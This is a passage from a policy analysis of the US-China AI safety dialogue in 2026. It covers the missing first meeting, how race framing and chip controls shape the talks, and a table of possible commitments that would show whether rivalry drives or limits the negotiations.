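American and Chinese officials have talked about AI, but there is no public sign that the formal dialogue met in November as planned. On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen summit, law professor Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described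 the next round as due that month.

The September trade talks took place before the leaders agreed to establish the dialogue, and their visible result was an agreement to hold more talks. They could still be counted as the first round, as Xinhua's reference to the "next exchange" and the commerce ministry's phrase "first dialogue" both imply. As of early December, neither government has published a definition of a serious incident or a shared method for testing models. The two governments may have met without announcing it, or they may be late. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

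Abiri wants the next discussion to cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would go further than an exchange of testing methods, because a requirement could delay a release, while an engineer can simply ignore a Chinese test.

### How race framing affects the people who want talks

Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that race framing makes politicians who want to cooperate look as if they are conceding an advantage, and leads each government to see the other's precautions as strategic moves. Xiao is especially worried about accidents. AI systems fail in ways that can look deliberate, and they act so fast that officials may have little time to find out what happened. A government that already sees the other as a rival will be quicker to assume an accident was deliberate.

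Samm Sacks of New America reported from Shanghai that the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 had undercut some Chinese safety advocates. An adviser in Beijing would struggle to recommend sharing safety research just after the White House had declared a race for "global dominance". Still, this is one observer's account, and the damage does not seem to have been permanent. China agreed to a dialogue in May 2026, and in November 2026 the party's theoretical journal warned of an intelligence explosion.

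American politicians take a risk too. Critics attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing with Chinese scientists. Sanders has held unpopular positions for decades and can probably withstand the criticism, but a new member of Congress from a closely divided district might avoid such meetings. Safety talks need support from some of those members to survive a change of president.

Some on the Chinese side suspect that American calls to slow down are meant to contain China. If both countries stopped developing more powerful models tomorrow, the United States would keep its lead of some months. Amodei supports a slowdown but also wants tighter controls on the chips China can buy. Bessent negotiates about safety while saying that America must stay ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the safety proposals and the efforts to stay ahead have the same purpose.

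Even if the suspicion is mistaken about motives, it could be right about the effect. Amodei gives reasons for slowing down that would apply even if China had no AI industry. But a Chinese leader asked to accept second place in a powerful technology would want something in return, most obviously better access to American chips. Brookings says the questions the two governments need to settle include how the dialogue relates to chip controls, what access China has to American models, and how to treat open-source models. Washington seems less willing to discuss chips as a safety matter than any other subject, though it has traded restrictions on them for rare-earth magnets.

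Xiao's remedy is to start small. The two countries could compare methods for evaluating models, agree on terms, and run joint or parallel exercises about system failures, especially failures whose cause is uncertain. Much of this resembles what Bessent promised in New York. The race narrative has not stopped a Treasury secretary and a Tsinghua scholar from proposing similar measures, although neither proposes anything that would hold either country back.

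### What rivalry does to the talks

One plausible reading of this record is that rivalry confines the talks to measures that slow neither side. The nuclear statement, the incident channel and the reported agreement on military decisions all fit this reading, as does Trump's refusal to consider a slowdown. Another is that rivalry is why the two governments are talking at all. Berkowitz observes that the September agreement acknowledges each country as a serious competitor to the other, and a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima described fierce competition behind the May agreement. Washington would have little need for an emergency channel with a country whose AI couldn't threaten it, and the Cold War hotline also connected two rivals.

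Rivalry may have both started the talks and limited them, because the fear that leads two governments to negotiate can also make them unwilling to concede anything. The evidence that it limited the talks is currently stronger, since Trump himself cited American leadership when he refused new guardrails. The evidence that it started them is mostly about timing, and two other developments from the same period could also explain the talks. AI became more dangerous, which would worry even friendly countries. Trump and Xi were also trying to repair their trade relationship, and officials may have added AI to the agenda because they were already meeting.

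Future agreements would help to separate these explanations, some much more than others.

| Possible commitment | Effect on AI development | What it would suggest if both governments accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| A list of reportable incidents, with deadlines | None | Little, since it fits both readings |
| Joint work to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons | Very small | Little, since friendly countries would want it too |
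| Advance notice of very large training runs | None directly, but it reveals progress | Rivalry is driving the talks, because the main benefit is to reassure a nervous competitor |
| A minimum period of testing before release | Small delays | Rivalry does not rule out every costly measure |
| A shared limit on training, with inspections | Large | Rivalry does not confine the talks to measures that slow neither side |

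A failure to agree on the last two would be harder to interpret. Companies might lobby against them, and inspectors might be unable to reliably check what a data centre is training. If negotiators solved the inspection problem and the president still refused because China might gain, rivalry would be the likely cause of the failure.

The trade explanation may be tested sooner, because Trump and Xi have yet to settle the future of their tariff truce. Reuters expected them to discuss it in Miami. If the truce collapses but the AI talks continue, the two governments must want the talks for some reason other than trade.
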